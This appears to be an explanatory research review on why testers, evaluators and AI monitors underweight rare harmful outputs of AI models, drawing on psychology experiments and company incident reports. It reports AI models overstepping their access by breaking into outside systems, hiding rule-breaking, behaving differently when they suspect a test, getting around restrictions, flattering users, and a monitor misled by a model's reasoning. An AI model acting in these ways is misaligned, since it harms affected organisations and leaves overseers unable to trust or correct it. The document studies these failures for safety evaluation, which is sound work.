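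The similar experiment did cover misses, the kind of error that matters most for safety. Some of its detectors erred only by raising false alarms, and others only by missing phishing emails. People agreed too readily with the worse detector when its errors were misses, and feedback reduced this. A harmful output that comes without a warning resembles a missed phishing email, because nothing prompts the user to look again.

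Stated figures can lose their influence once people use a system. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people trusted a system more if they had read that it was highly accurate, but this effect shrank when they experienced lower accuracy. When harms are rare, people's experience will usually be better than the stated figure. For example, someone might read that a model is harmful once in 1,000 outputs and then see 100 harmless ones. If experience weakens the influence of the stated figure here too, that user will become too relaxed about the risk.

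### Trusting automation that nearly always works

In research on pilots and control-room operators, "complacency" means checking an automated system too little. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes how it might build up. Each correct recommendation increases the operator's trust, so she checks less. As long as the system keeps working, checking less has no bad consequences, which encourages her to check even less. A failure should lower her trust and make her check more.

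To test this, the researchers had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the students could click on tank levels, flow rates and graphs to verify each diagnosis before accepting it. The students had already learned to find faults without the aid. The researchers told them the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis.

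Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All then received 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many accepted that last diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the last one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |

Overall, 20% of the students who had never seen the aid fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had.

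The evidence that trouble-free experience makes people complacent is weaker. Students accepted the wrong diagnosis no more often after 20 correct ones than after 5. Among those who worked with the aid for two hours, the share of relevant readings they opened did not fall significantly over time. It averaged 92% for students who saw no early failure and 97% for those who saw one. Twenty correct diagnoses may be too few to make students complacent, or they may have been complacent from the start because the aid had also worked perfectly during practice.

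In the spacecraft experiment, students' trust fell sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they went on checking almost everything. In Barron and Yechiam's gambling experiments, by contrast, students overestimated the chance of a loss and gambled anyway. Checking was easy in the spacecraft experiment, which may explain the difference. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice often has no comparable readings to check the answer against.

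Of the 11 students who accepted the last diagnosis, six hadn't opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway. So most of these students didn't notice the evidence, and at most one noticed it but gave it too little weight.

For the students with no earlier failure, the aid was wrong once in 6 or once in 21 diagnoses. The results may not hold for much rarer failures.

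### Generative AI that often makes mistakes

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, used bids to measure how much people rely on AI. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group. People then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it drew the right diagram.

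A computer picked a random price for each task, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. People do best under this rule if they bid exactly what using the tool is worth to them. Someone who expected the tool to succeed 90% of the time and cared only about average winnings would bid 0.9 × $0.50 = $0.45.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that matches the observed success rate |
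|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Four more errors lowered the average bid by only $0.06, when they should have lowered it by $0.20. The average bid after one error was what someone should bid if they expected the tool to fail 46% of the time. That looks like overweighting, but people may also have doubted they could write a good prompt, or disliked the effort. Ten attempts are also limited evidence, so people may sensibly have relied partly on what they already believed about AI.

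This experiment can't measure the description–experience gap. After the ten attempts, everyone saw a summary of the results, such as the percentage of errors, so everyone had both experience and a description. Anthis and colleagues also fixed the number of errors in each group, which removed sampling error.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to comparing experience with description, although it isn't a controlled test of either. It asked people about ways in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks for a user) can fail. Of 365 ratings, 187 concerned failures the person had experienced, and 114 concerned failures they found plausible but had never experienced. People rated the failures they had experienced as less severe, and were more willing to delegate to an agent in future.

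This fits the usual gap, but other explanations are possible. People who delegate more have more chances to see failures. Those who suffered a serious failure may have stopped using agents and so may not have taken part. When two people rate the same type of failure, one may also be thinking of a minor case that happened and the other of an imagined disaster.

People who have seen a model fail still have to judge what that failure implies about other requests. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, 2024) asked people how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its response to a different question and asked again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate.

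The researchers used nearly 19,000 such answers to build a model of how people generalise, then applied it to real language models. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people became overconfident about the largest models after brief use.

If people generalise about harm in the same way, someone who sees a model give dangerous advice about a drug may still trust it with a question about electrical wiring. That trust would be reasonable if the two risks were unrelated, but a serious mistake if the same weakness caused both.

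### Harm that users don't recognise

Users of an AI model may never find out that an answer was wrong, and then they can't learn from it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments that show how much this matters.

Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

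The table shows how often people adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

In the first two experiments, participants had felt unsure about the fifth question. In the third, they had answered it correctly with 95% confidence on average, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer.

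People relied less on an assistant that had always been wrong when they received feedback, but without feedback its record made no significant difference. People in the second experiment rated the assistants that had been wrong as making more errors than the one that had been right, but this did not affect whether they took the advice.

These errors were not rare, but if people can't tell from experience that an assistant is always wrong, they are unlikely to notice that another is wrong once in 1,000 answers. The comparison has limits, because the questions were hard and the assistant was trying to persuade people. Its explanations probably hid its errors, since in the third experiment 42% of people who had a conversation with it adopted its answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line hint. Most people would also need no feedback to recognise some harmful outputs, such as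 instructions for making a bomb.

Feedback can also make people trust a model too much. In the third experiment, when the assistant had been right four times, 67% of people with feedback gave up their own correct answer, compared with 38% of those without. Yet four correct answers are compatible with an error rate as high as 53%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Users who check a model's first few answers and find them correct may therefore be more likely to accept its first mistake than users who check none.

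The fourth experiment compared an AI assistant with human advisers. People ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with the human in 65%, and the AI was already more persuasive in the first conversation. Across the experiments, Jones, Wong and colleagues found that reliance on AI tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors. Someone who never recognises a harmful output may therefore keep the trust they started with. Their complacency would then come from what they believed before using the model rather than from the description–experience gap.

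Other work also suggests feedback is important. *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025) cites research by Wang and colleagues for the view that users are insensitive to a system's reliability unless they have an accurate description or feedback. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* reports that feedback on outcomes affected trust in AI more reliably than making the model easier to interpret, though neither feedback nor interpretability did much to improve people's performance on a prediction task.

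People often fail to correct an AI system's mistakes even when they could. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people recovered from a wrong AI prediction 16% of the time when a language model explained the prediction and 38% of the time when they saw predicted probabilities. In research cited by *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, non-experts often accepted incorrect image labels as valid, so the systems seemed more accurate than they were.

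If users recognised only 16% of harmful outputs, a harm probability of 1 in 1,000 would look like 1 in 6,250. Even users who remembered every outcome and weighted it properly would underestimate the risk about sixfold.

Some feedback also arrives too late to be useful. Jones, Wong and colleagues give financial, dietary and career advice as examples, where the result may take a long time to appear and have several causes. Someone who loses money years after following a chatbot's bad investment plan may not learn anything about the chatbot from the loss. The gap is therefore most relevant to failures that users can recognise quickly, such as an insult or code that crashes.

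### Missing harm while looking for it

Red-teamers and evaluators deliberately look for harmful outputs, but people often miss rare things even when searching for them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. They usually study it by asking people whether an image contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag.

*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, by Wolfe and colleagues, established in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. When the researchers reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same effect with letters, road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions, and in trained radiologists and airport screeners as well as novices.

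Missing harmful outputs makes the problem of small samples worse. If a model's harm probability is 1 in 1,000, a tester who misses 30% of the harmful outputs has to read about 4,280 outputs for a 95% chance of noticing one, compared with 2,995 for a tester who misses none. If a tester who misses 30% notices no harm in 520 outputs, the upper limit on the harm probability is 0.82% instead of 0.57%.

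Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that as targets become rarer, people demand more evidence before they report one and may also stop searching sooner. Rarity barely affects people's ability to tell targets from other things.

Demanding more evidence can be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer mentally scores each output for harmfulness. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless outputs and on d for harmful ones. She reports an output if its score is above a threshold. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

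threshold = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(1 − p)F / (pM)]

Here, p is the share of outputs that are harmful, F measures how bad a false alarm is, and M measures how bad a miss is. Suppose d is 2 and both errors are equally bad. When half the outputs are harmful, the best threshold is 1, and she misses 16% of the harmful ones. When 1% are harmful, the best threshold rises to 3.3, and she misses 90% of them.

But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is still 1 when 1% of outputs are harmful. When 1 in 1,000 are harmful, a miss would have to be 999 times as bad to keep the threshold at 1. So a reviewer who misses more harmful outputs as they become rarer may be making a sensible trade-off, unless a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as it probably is for an output that could help someone make a weapon.

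In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Incentives may help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones, but that rarity affected performance more than reward did.

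All these experiments used visual displays. Someone who reads a thousand chatbot replies also has to watch for something rare, but by judging meaning instead of spotting a shape. The effect may be larger or smaller for text.

### When "harmful" starts to mean more

Feedback can make the low-prevalence effect worse. When people search for rare targets and learn after each image whether they were right, most of the feedback confirms that there was no target. According to Caruso and colleagues, this makes people more reluctant to report a target.

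Without feedback, people can make the opposite error. In 2018, Levari and colleagues asked people to classify items one at a time. When blue dots became rare, people started to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare, people widened those categories too.

Lyu and colleagues later found that people in a classification task widened a rare category when they got no feedback and narrowed it when they did. The widening is less consistent in other tasks. When people looked for road hazards or a particular type of blood cell without feedback, they did not become stricter as the targets became rarer, but they did not clearly become more lenient either.

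People who review AI outputs may widen their definition of "harmful" as harmful outputs become rarer, because the word has no sharp boundary and they may get no feedback on their judgements. Suppose an evaluator flags 20 of 1,000 outputs from an old model, all of them seriously harmful. A new model produces only two such outputs in 1,000, but she also flags ten mildly rude replies that she would previously have accepted. The harm rate seems to have fallen from 2% to 1.2%, but it has actually fallen to 0.2%. She could avoid this error by judging outputs from both models in one shuffled, unlabelled set.

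Reviewers are more likely to miss a harm when it is clearly defined and they get quick feedback. For example, a reviewer might check a model's code for a particular kind of security hole, with an automated test to confirm each answer. After hundreds of confirmed "no"s, she might need stronger evidence before saying "yes". A company could therefore overestimate vague harms and underestimate well-defined ones, although this is an inference from experiments with dots, faces and cells.

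### Planting known examples

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped people find more rare targets. That method inserted short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tried a variation on this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in 10% of 250 displays, on which the students received no feedback. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback. Some students saw these displays in a single block, where half contained a T. Others saw them scattered among the ordinary displays, and all 50 contained a T.

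Both methods helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without a detectable increase in false alarms. Students also searched for slightly longer before deciding there was no T (3.0 seconds instead of 2.8).

In later experiments, the benefit of planted targets depended on how often they matched the real ones, so planting one kind of target did little to help people find another. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly because they make targets seem more common, and that the feedback alone does not explain the benefit.

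Airports already do something similar with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners when they have spotted a fake. An AI company could likewise mix known harmful outputs into the ones its reviewers read. If it planted only instructions for making poisons, though, reviewers might not get better at noticing sabotaged code.

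The company might also need to add many harmful outputs. When Becker and colleagues scattered the extra displays among the ordinary ones, a quarter of all displays contained a T. If a model's harm probability were 1 in 1,000, the company would have to add about 330 harmful outputs to every 1,000 real ones to reach that share. Fewer might be enough, but the first experiment tested only one amount.

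Planted outputs would also help the company measure how many harmful outputs its reviewers miss. If a reviewer finds 35 of 50 planted outputs, she probably misses about 30% of similar real ones, and the company can raise its estimate of the harm probability to account for them.

Having two people check everything may work as well as planting known cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting them did not improve cancer detection over having two people screen each case. Becker and colleagues note that studies have had mixed results on whether a second searcher reduces the low-prevalence effect, and that a second searcher can be expensive.

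### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have had people decide whether to rely on an AI model that produces harmful outputs less than 1% of the time. The spacecraft aid came closest of the systems described here, with one wrong diagnosis in 21. Wolfe and colleagues tested targets as rare as 1%, but their participants were searching for the targets, not deciding whether to trust a system.

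Researchers could test for the gap directly by having one group read a model's harm probability and another group use the model. They would tell some of the users which outputs were harmful and leave the others to recognise the harm themselves. A further group would read a summary of exactly what one of the users had seen. Researchers could then tell whether users neglected harm because it never appeared, because they didn't recognise it, or because they gave it too little weight.

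If the harm probability were 1 in 1,000 and each user read 100 outputs, the researchers would need about 525 users for 50 of them to see at least one harmful output. Together, the users would read 52,500 outputs. The researchers could save effort by planting a harmful output in some users' samples, but those users would see harm at ten times the true rate.

The harm would also have to matter to participants without hurting them. Researchers could use wrong answers that cost participants part of their bonus, as in the gambling experiments. But people may care less about losing a dollar than about chatbot advice that could have killed someone.

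## Are professional evaluators and red-teamers protected?

Most people in the experiments described so far were students or online volunteers. Professional evaluators and red-teamers have training, colleagues and software, which may stop them from neglecting rare harmful outputs. No published experiment seems to have measured how much weight professionals give to a rare failure.

A few studies come close to testing whether professionals underweight rare harms. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people red-teamed language models for stereotypes about groups they belonged to and were unusually good at detecting subtle bias. This is evidence about whether people recognise harm, but it doesn't show how they weigh it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested people who judged debates about fictional detective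 stories, but they came from an online panel rather than evaluation teams.

The remaining evidence is indirect. It comes from how professionals' work differs from the experiments, and from AI companies' accounts of problems they missed.

### Reasons to expect protection

Red-teamers see more failures because they look for them. Suppose ordinary requests to a model produce a harmful output once in 1,000 tries, and a skilled attacker can raise that to once in 20. After 100 tries each, an ordinary user has a 10% chance of having seen a harmful output, and the attacker has a 99% chance. Most of the gap in free sampling seems to come from samples that don't include the rare outcome, and the attacker will rarely have such a sample.

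Teams can also combine their findings. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a public exercise in which 457 participants tried to get as many rule-breaking outputs as possible from three models. In a group that size, one person's lucky run hardly matters, as long as someone adds up the counts.

Organisers can keep testers from going easy on a model because of its good record by hiding which model they are testing. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), the researchers assigned red-teamers at random to one of four types of model and did not tell them which.

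A software log keeps a harmful output on record however many harmless ones follow it, so evaluators don't have to remember it. A company can also decide before testing how many harmful outputs will block a release, so that nobody has to judge afterwards how much a failure matters.

Such rules cover only the harms written into them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. At the time, OpenAI used its hallucination and deception evaluations more to track progress than to block launches.

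### Reasons to doubt it

Even large tests are small compared with deployment. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts in targeted tests. When it monitored real use, it found clear attempts by earlier versions to cover up rule-breaking in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. At that rate, a sample of 100,000 transcripts would have at most a 10% chance of including one. Targeted tests should provoke bad behaviour more often than ordinary use, but only if someone has thought of the right situation to test.

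Red-teamers also choose what to try next and when to stop. If they want to produce as many violations as possible, they will do better with a prompt that gets a mildly offensive reply one time in five than with one that gets a dangerous reply one time in 1,000. In 100 tries, the first prompt will yield about 20 violations and the second probably none. A contest that counts violations could therefore steer people away from the rarest and worst failures, although nobody seems to have tested this.

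People tend to give a system more freedom when it has behaved well. This can be sensible, but the system built that record when it had less freedom. For example, a model that has done a thousand tasks without trouble may have been supervised on all of them.

Finally, the person who approves a release may not have read the harmful outputs. She may have seen one figure in a report and had hundreds of good sessions with the model. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, a system's stated accuracy influenced people less after they had used the system. If the same is true of her, she may give her own sessions more weight than the figure.

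### What an attack can tell an evaluator

Attackers choose unusual prompts, so their success rate doesn't measure how often a model causes harm in ordinary use, and it may not show which of two models is safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them, because the rates measure different things or measure them badly.

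Kaur explains that an attack's high success rate can be uninformative, because its value as evidence depends on how much more often the attack succeeds against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. The table applies Bayes' rule to three of Kaur's illustrative pairs of success rates, assuming the evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is unsafe.

| Success against unsafe models | Success against acceptable models | Chance the model is unsafe if the attack fails | Chance the model is unsafe if it succeeds |
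|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 85% | 40% | 51% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

If an unsafe model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful output in an ordinary test, and an acceptable model has a 1 in 2,000 chance, then one failed attack of the kind in the top row is as reassuring as about 4,400 harmless outputs from that test. Skilled red-teaming can therefore provide evidence that ordinary testing would need thousands more outputs to match.

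A red-teamer who can break every model learns nothing from breaking another one. If she gives the result little weight, she may seem to be underweighting the harm, but she is reasoning correctly. She would be wrong to conclude that the model is safe in ordinary use, because her attack gave her no evidence about that.

### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers count such events as successes and feel safer after them. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied near misses as one reason people are underprepared for known hazards such as hurricanes. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier on Security, 2015) quotes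 their main finding that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risks.

An AI agent can fail without doing any damage. Suppose an agent takes a dangerous action once in 10,000 tasks, and the action does damage one time in ten. After 50,000 tasks, it will have taken about five dangerous actions, but there is a 61% chance that none has done any damage. A company that records only damage will therefore probably have a clean record, when recording every dangerous action would have given it about five warnings.

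People can also see the same near miss in two ways. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace health and safety professionals, distinguishes "resilient" near misses, where good precautions prevented the accident, from "vulnerable" ones, where luck prevented it. If a filter blocks a model's dangerous reply, one evaluator may conclude that the filter works and another that the model is dangerous. Both may be right, but only the second will worry about replies the filter doesn't catch.

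According to AIHA, safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely treat near misses as warnings before anything bad happens. It would be good news if AI evaluators thought the same way, but AIHA's description doesn't show that they do.

### More freedom for a more reliable model

AI companies have published several accounts of failures that their testing missed. These cases can show whether neglect of rare harms is a plausible explanation for a failure, but not how often evaluators neglect them, because the companies wrote the accounts themselves after discovering a problem.

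In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, meaning the one that behaved most nearly as its developers intended. Yet Anthropic also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its releases. Staff had found the model so reliable that they used it widely, often giving it more access and checking in less often than with earlier models. On rare occasions it took reckless actions to complete difficult tasks, and some early versions tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions.

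This resembles the build-up of complacency that Reichenbach and colleagues describe, but staff need not have underweighted anything. Anthropic compares the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because they follow her to more dangerous places. Suppose a new model fails half as often per task, but people give it three times as many tasks and each failure does twice as much damage. The expected harm is then

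0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3

times as high as before. A company could know this and still think that the benefits justify it.

Anthropic put the risk in writing and urged outside users not to deploy the model where reckless actions could do harm that is hard to reverse. A written warning doesn't prove that people gave the risk enough weight in practice, since the students in Barron and Yechiam's study overestimated the chance of a loss and gambled anyway. But nothing in Anthropic's account shows that its staff did the same.

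Anthropic made a clearer error at the start, when it first let staff use the early versions without knowing how risky they were. It had kept the first deployable version out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, but its tests had missed the most concerning behaviours.

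Anthropic gives several reasons for missing the behaviour. Its automated auditor had trouble imitating very long sessions, rare behaviours take many transcripts to find, few people had access to the model, and the short deadline encouraged the team to focus on blatant failures. These reasons mostly explain why the behaviour was absent from the sample, not why anyone would discount it. The closest thing to a discounted warning was loosely similar behaviour that monitoring had found during training. This raised some concern, but Anthropic couldn't tell how it would carry over to real use.

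Anthropic also considered whether the model behaved better because it suspected a test. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that the model privately considered that it might be in a test. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour and had limited effects on others. Suspicion of a test may therefore have hidden some problems, but long sessions and rare behaviour seem to explain more of what the 24-hour review missed.

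The same document shows evaluators treating a trouble-free record with caution. Earlier models had shown no signs of dangerous hidden goals after release, and Anthropic counted this as evidence that Mythos Preview had no such goals. But it gave this evidence less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance than previous models had been.

Anthropic has also tested its auditing methods on models it trained to misbehave. The audits detected the problem in the first three exercises but missed it in the fourth, where the model misbehaved only after repeated use with the same saved notes. The harmful behaviour didn't occur during the audit, so the auditors couldn't have underweighted it. Anthropic's separate monitoring system detected the behaviour.

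### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it got around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that reviews whole sessions, and then restored limited access.

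The change in how the model was used explains this case well. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something unwanted each hour, a one-hour test has a 0.1% chance of revealing it, while a 100-hour session has a 9.5% chance. The new model was also more persistent, so its behaviour in short tests may have been a poor guide to what it would do after many failed attempts.

OpenAI did the opposite of underweighting when it suspended a model over a few bad sessions, even though the model had just produced an impressive result. Underweighting would be more likely after access resumed. OpenAI reported several weeks without serious circumvention of its safeguards and said it was adjusting them to interrupt users less often. It aimed to do this without weakening them, but after a run of good weeks people might be tempted to loosen safeguards too much.

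### The Claude security incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

These incidents were rare relative to the number of transcripts, since Anthropic scanned about 481 million and found no others of similar or worse severity. But in most of those transcripts, the model may never have had an opportunity to do anything similar. When Anthropic simulated the situation, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The older Opus 4.8 did so in 39%.

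The harmful action was therefore common in a rare situation, and a tester could have run millions of ordinary tasks without learning this. Before release, Anthropic found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in tests of its behaviour. But none of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Narrow testing explains the missed warning better than underweighting does.

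Anthropic warns against taking the 82% figure at face value, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often such situations arise in real use. The models also took severely harmful actions only when they treated the situation as fake in some way, and it was in fact simulated. Suspicion of a test seems to have made the models behave worse, so it can't explain why testing missed the problem.

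Underweighting is more plausible in an earlier decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which included some exercises meant to teach the model appropriate limits. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now believes dropping the exercises was a mistake.

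Employees noticed the better usability directly, while the difference in safety was small and uncertain. Choosing between versions in this situation can go wrong even without bias, because a modest improvement in usefulness can be obvious after a day's work, while a small difference in safety can be missed even in a large test. Suppose one version produces harmful outputs at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1.5 in 1,000. A test of 10,000 outputs from each would find about 10 harmful outputs from the safer version and 15 from the other on average, but nearly one time in five, the less safe version would produce no more harmful outputs than the safer one.

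Someone who ignored the safety difference because she had rarely seen it matter would have made the same choice as someone who judged the evidence too weak. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favor usability, since it expected its users to share that preference. The published account doesn't give enough information to distinguish these explanations.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, partly because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In September, it had to revise that judgment, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Calling an incident an operational failure can give people less reason to worry about the model, just as calling a near miss a success can.

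Anthropic had described milder versions of the same behaviour in earlier reports, and it wrote that the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. Underestimating severity in this way would lead evaluators to give a rare failure too little weight even if they knew exactly how often it happened. In a later report on new models, Anthropic changed its assessment, citing "increased uncertainty" because of the incidents.

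### When the testers were worried and the numbers looked good

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". But the formal evaluations looked good, and so did a trial of the new version with a small number of users. OpenAI launched it, and later called this the wrong decision.

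The description–experience gap is a poor explanation for this case. Sycophancy was a general change in tone, not a rare event, and people with direct experience were more worried than those who relied on summary figures. None of OpenAI's launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, and user approval was a bad substitute because people often like flattery. User approval was also a commercially attractive measure, and OpenAI says users' positive response was the deciding factor in the launch.

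OpenAI has since promised to block launches over qualitative warnings even when the measured results look good. That should help with problems that affect many conversations, but it will help less with a harm that occurs once in 100,000 replies, because testers will probably not encounter it.

### AI agents as evaluators

AI models now do some of the evaluation. When Anthropic searched for further incidents, it had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic filter had flagged. Using a model avoids the problem of reviewer boredom, but the model may still give rare events too little weight.

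Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave repeated choices to 110 people and two small language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Each participant or AI agent did one task for 100 rounds and saw the payoffs of both options after every round. Two of the tasks had a rare outcome. The models received their past results either as an ordinary chat or as a complete list in every prompt, so each model has two figures.

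| Gamble (the other option always paid 0) | Average payoff | People who gambled | Gemini: chat, list | GPT: chat, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of winning 1, otherwise lose 10 | −0.1 | 71% | 85%, 74% | 82%, 90% |
| 90% chance of losing 1, otherwise win 10 | 0.1 | 28% | 14%, 16% | 49%, 33% |

The percentages are shares of all choices. People and models both chose as if they underweighted the rare outcome, and the models often did so more strongly. They still did so when given a complete list of results, which they could have used to work out which option had paid more.

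The models reached these choices differently from people. Across four tasks, they picked the option that had just paid more in 78% to 91% of rounds on average, compared with 67% for people. After a rare loss, the models avoided the gamble for one round and then largely returned to it. People instead showed the wavy recency effect and, unlike the models, were more likely to switch options after any surprise, even when their last choice had turned out well.

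An evaluator that considered only the latest output would be useless for rare harms. If 1 in 1,000 outputs were harmful, it would favour release after 999 of every 1,000. Its verdict would also change if someone moved a harmful output to the end, so developers can check for the problem simply by reordering the outputs.

Newer models may do better. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 language models and 360 people on choices between two gambles, either stating the odds or showing a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The format made only a modest difference to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but a large difference to conversational models. Comparisons between related models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key reason for this difference.

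When given a list of payoffs, every model moved further from the choices that would maximise the average payoff, while people moved closer to them. But Ge and colleagues measured this shift across all choices, so the result doesn't show that the models underweighted rare outcomes in particular. These models also read each list all at once, like an evaluator with a spreadsheet, whereas the models in the 2025 study learned from one result at a time.

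An AI reviewer can fail to recognise harmful behaviour even when that behaviour is in the record it reviews. Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, which described the setting as a simulation, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the actions as harmless.

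## Which remedies have been tested?

Anthropic's monitor flagged about fifty times as many actions once researchers removed the model's written reasoning from the record. People might also judge risks better if they were given different information beforehand. Psychologists have tested several ways of changing that information, and have also tried paying people more and charging them for risky choices.

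A remedy can correct people's beliefs without changing what they do, so the most useful experiments measured choices. None seems to have involved people deciding whether to release an AI model. Applying these remedies to AI testing therefore means extrapolating, mostly from experiments on gambles and medicine.

### Higher stakes and compulsory samples

A company could pay testers more or set them a quota so that they don't stop sampling too soon, but this may not eliminate the underweighting of rare harms. In the experiments that Wulff and colleagues collected, gaps of 13 to 23 percentage points remained even with higher payments and with large or complete samples.

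Requiring testers to review 500 outputs would stop them from approving a model after a handful of prompts. But if 1 in 1,000 outputs were harmful, most testers would still see none, and they might feel more confident than before that the model was safe.

### Naming harms that testers haven't seen

Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, tested an easier remedy. They had 111 students draw ten times from each option in the 2004 problems. Before choosing, some students saw labels listing only the outcomes they had drawn, and others saw labels listing every possible outcome. Neither set of labels gave probabilities.

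The table shows how many students chose the option with the better average payoff in the three problems with the rarest outcomes.

| Better option, and the alternative | Never drew the rare outcome, and the label left it out | Never drew it, but the label listed it | Drew it |
|---|---|---|---|
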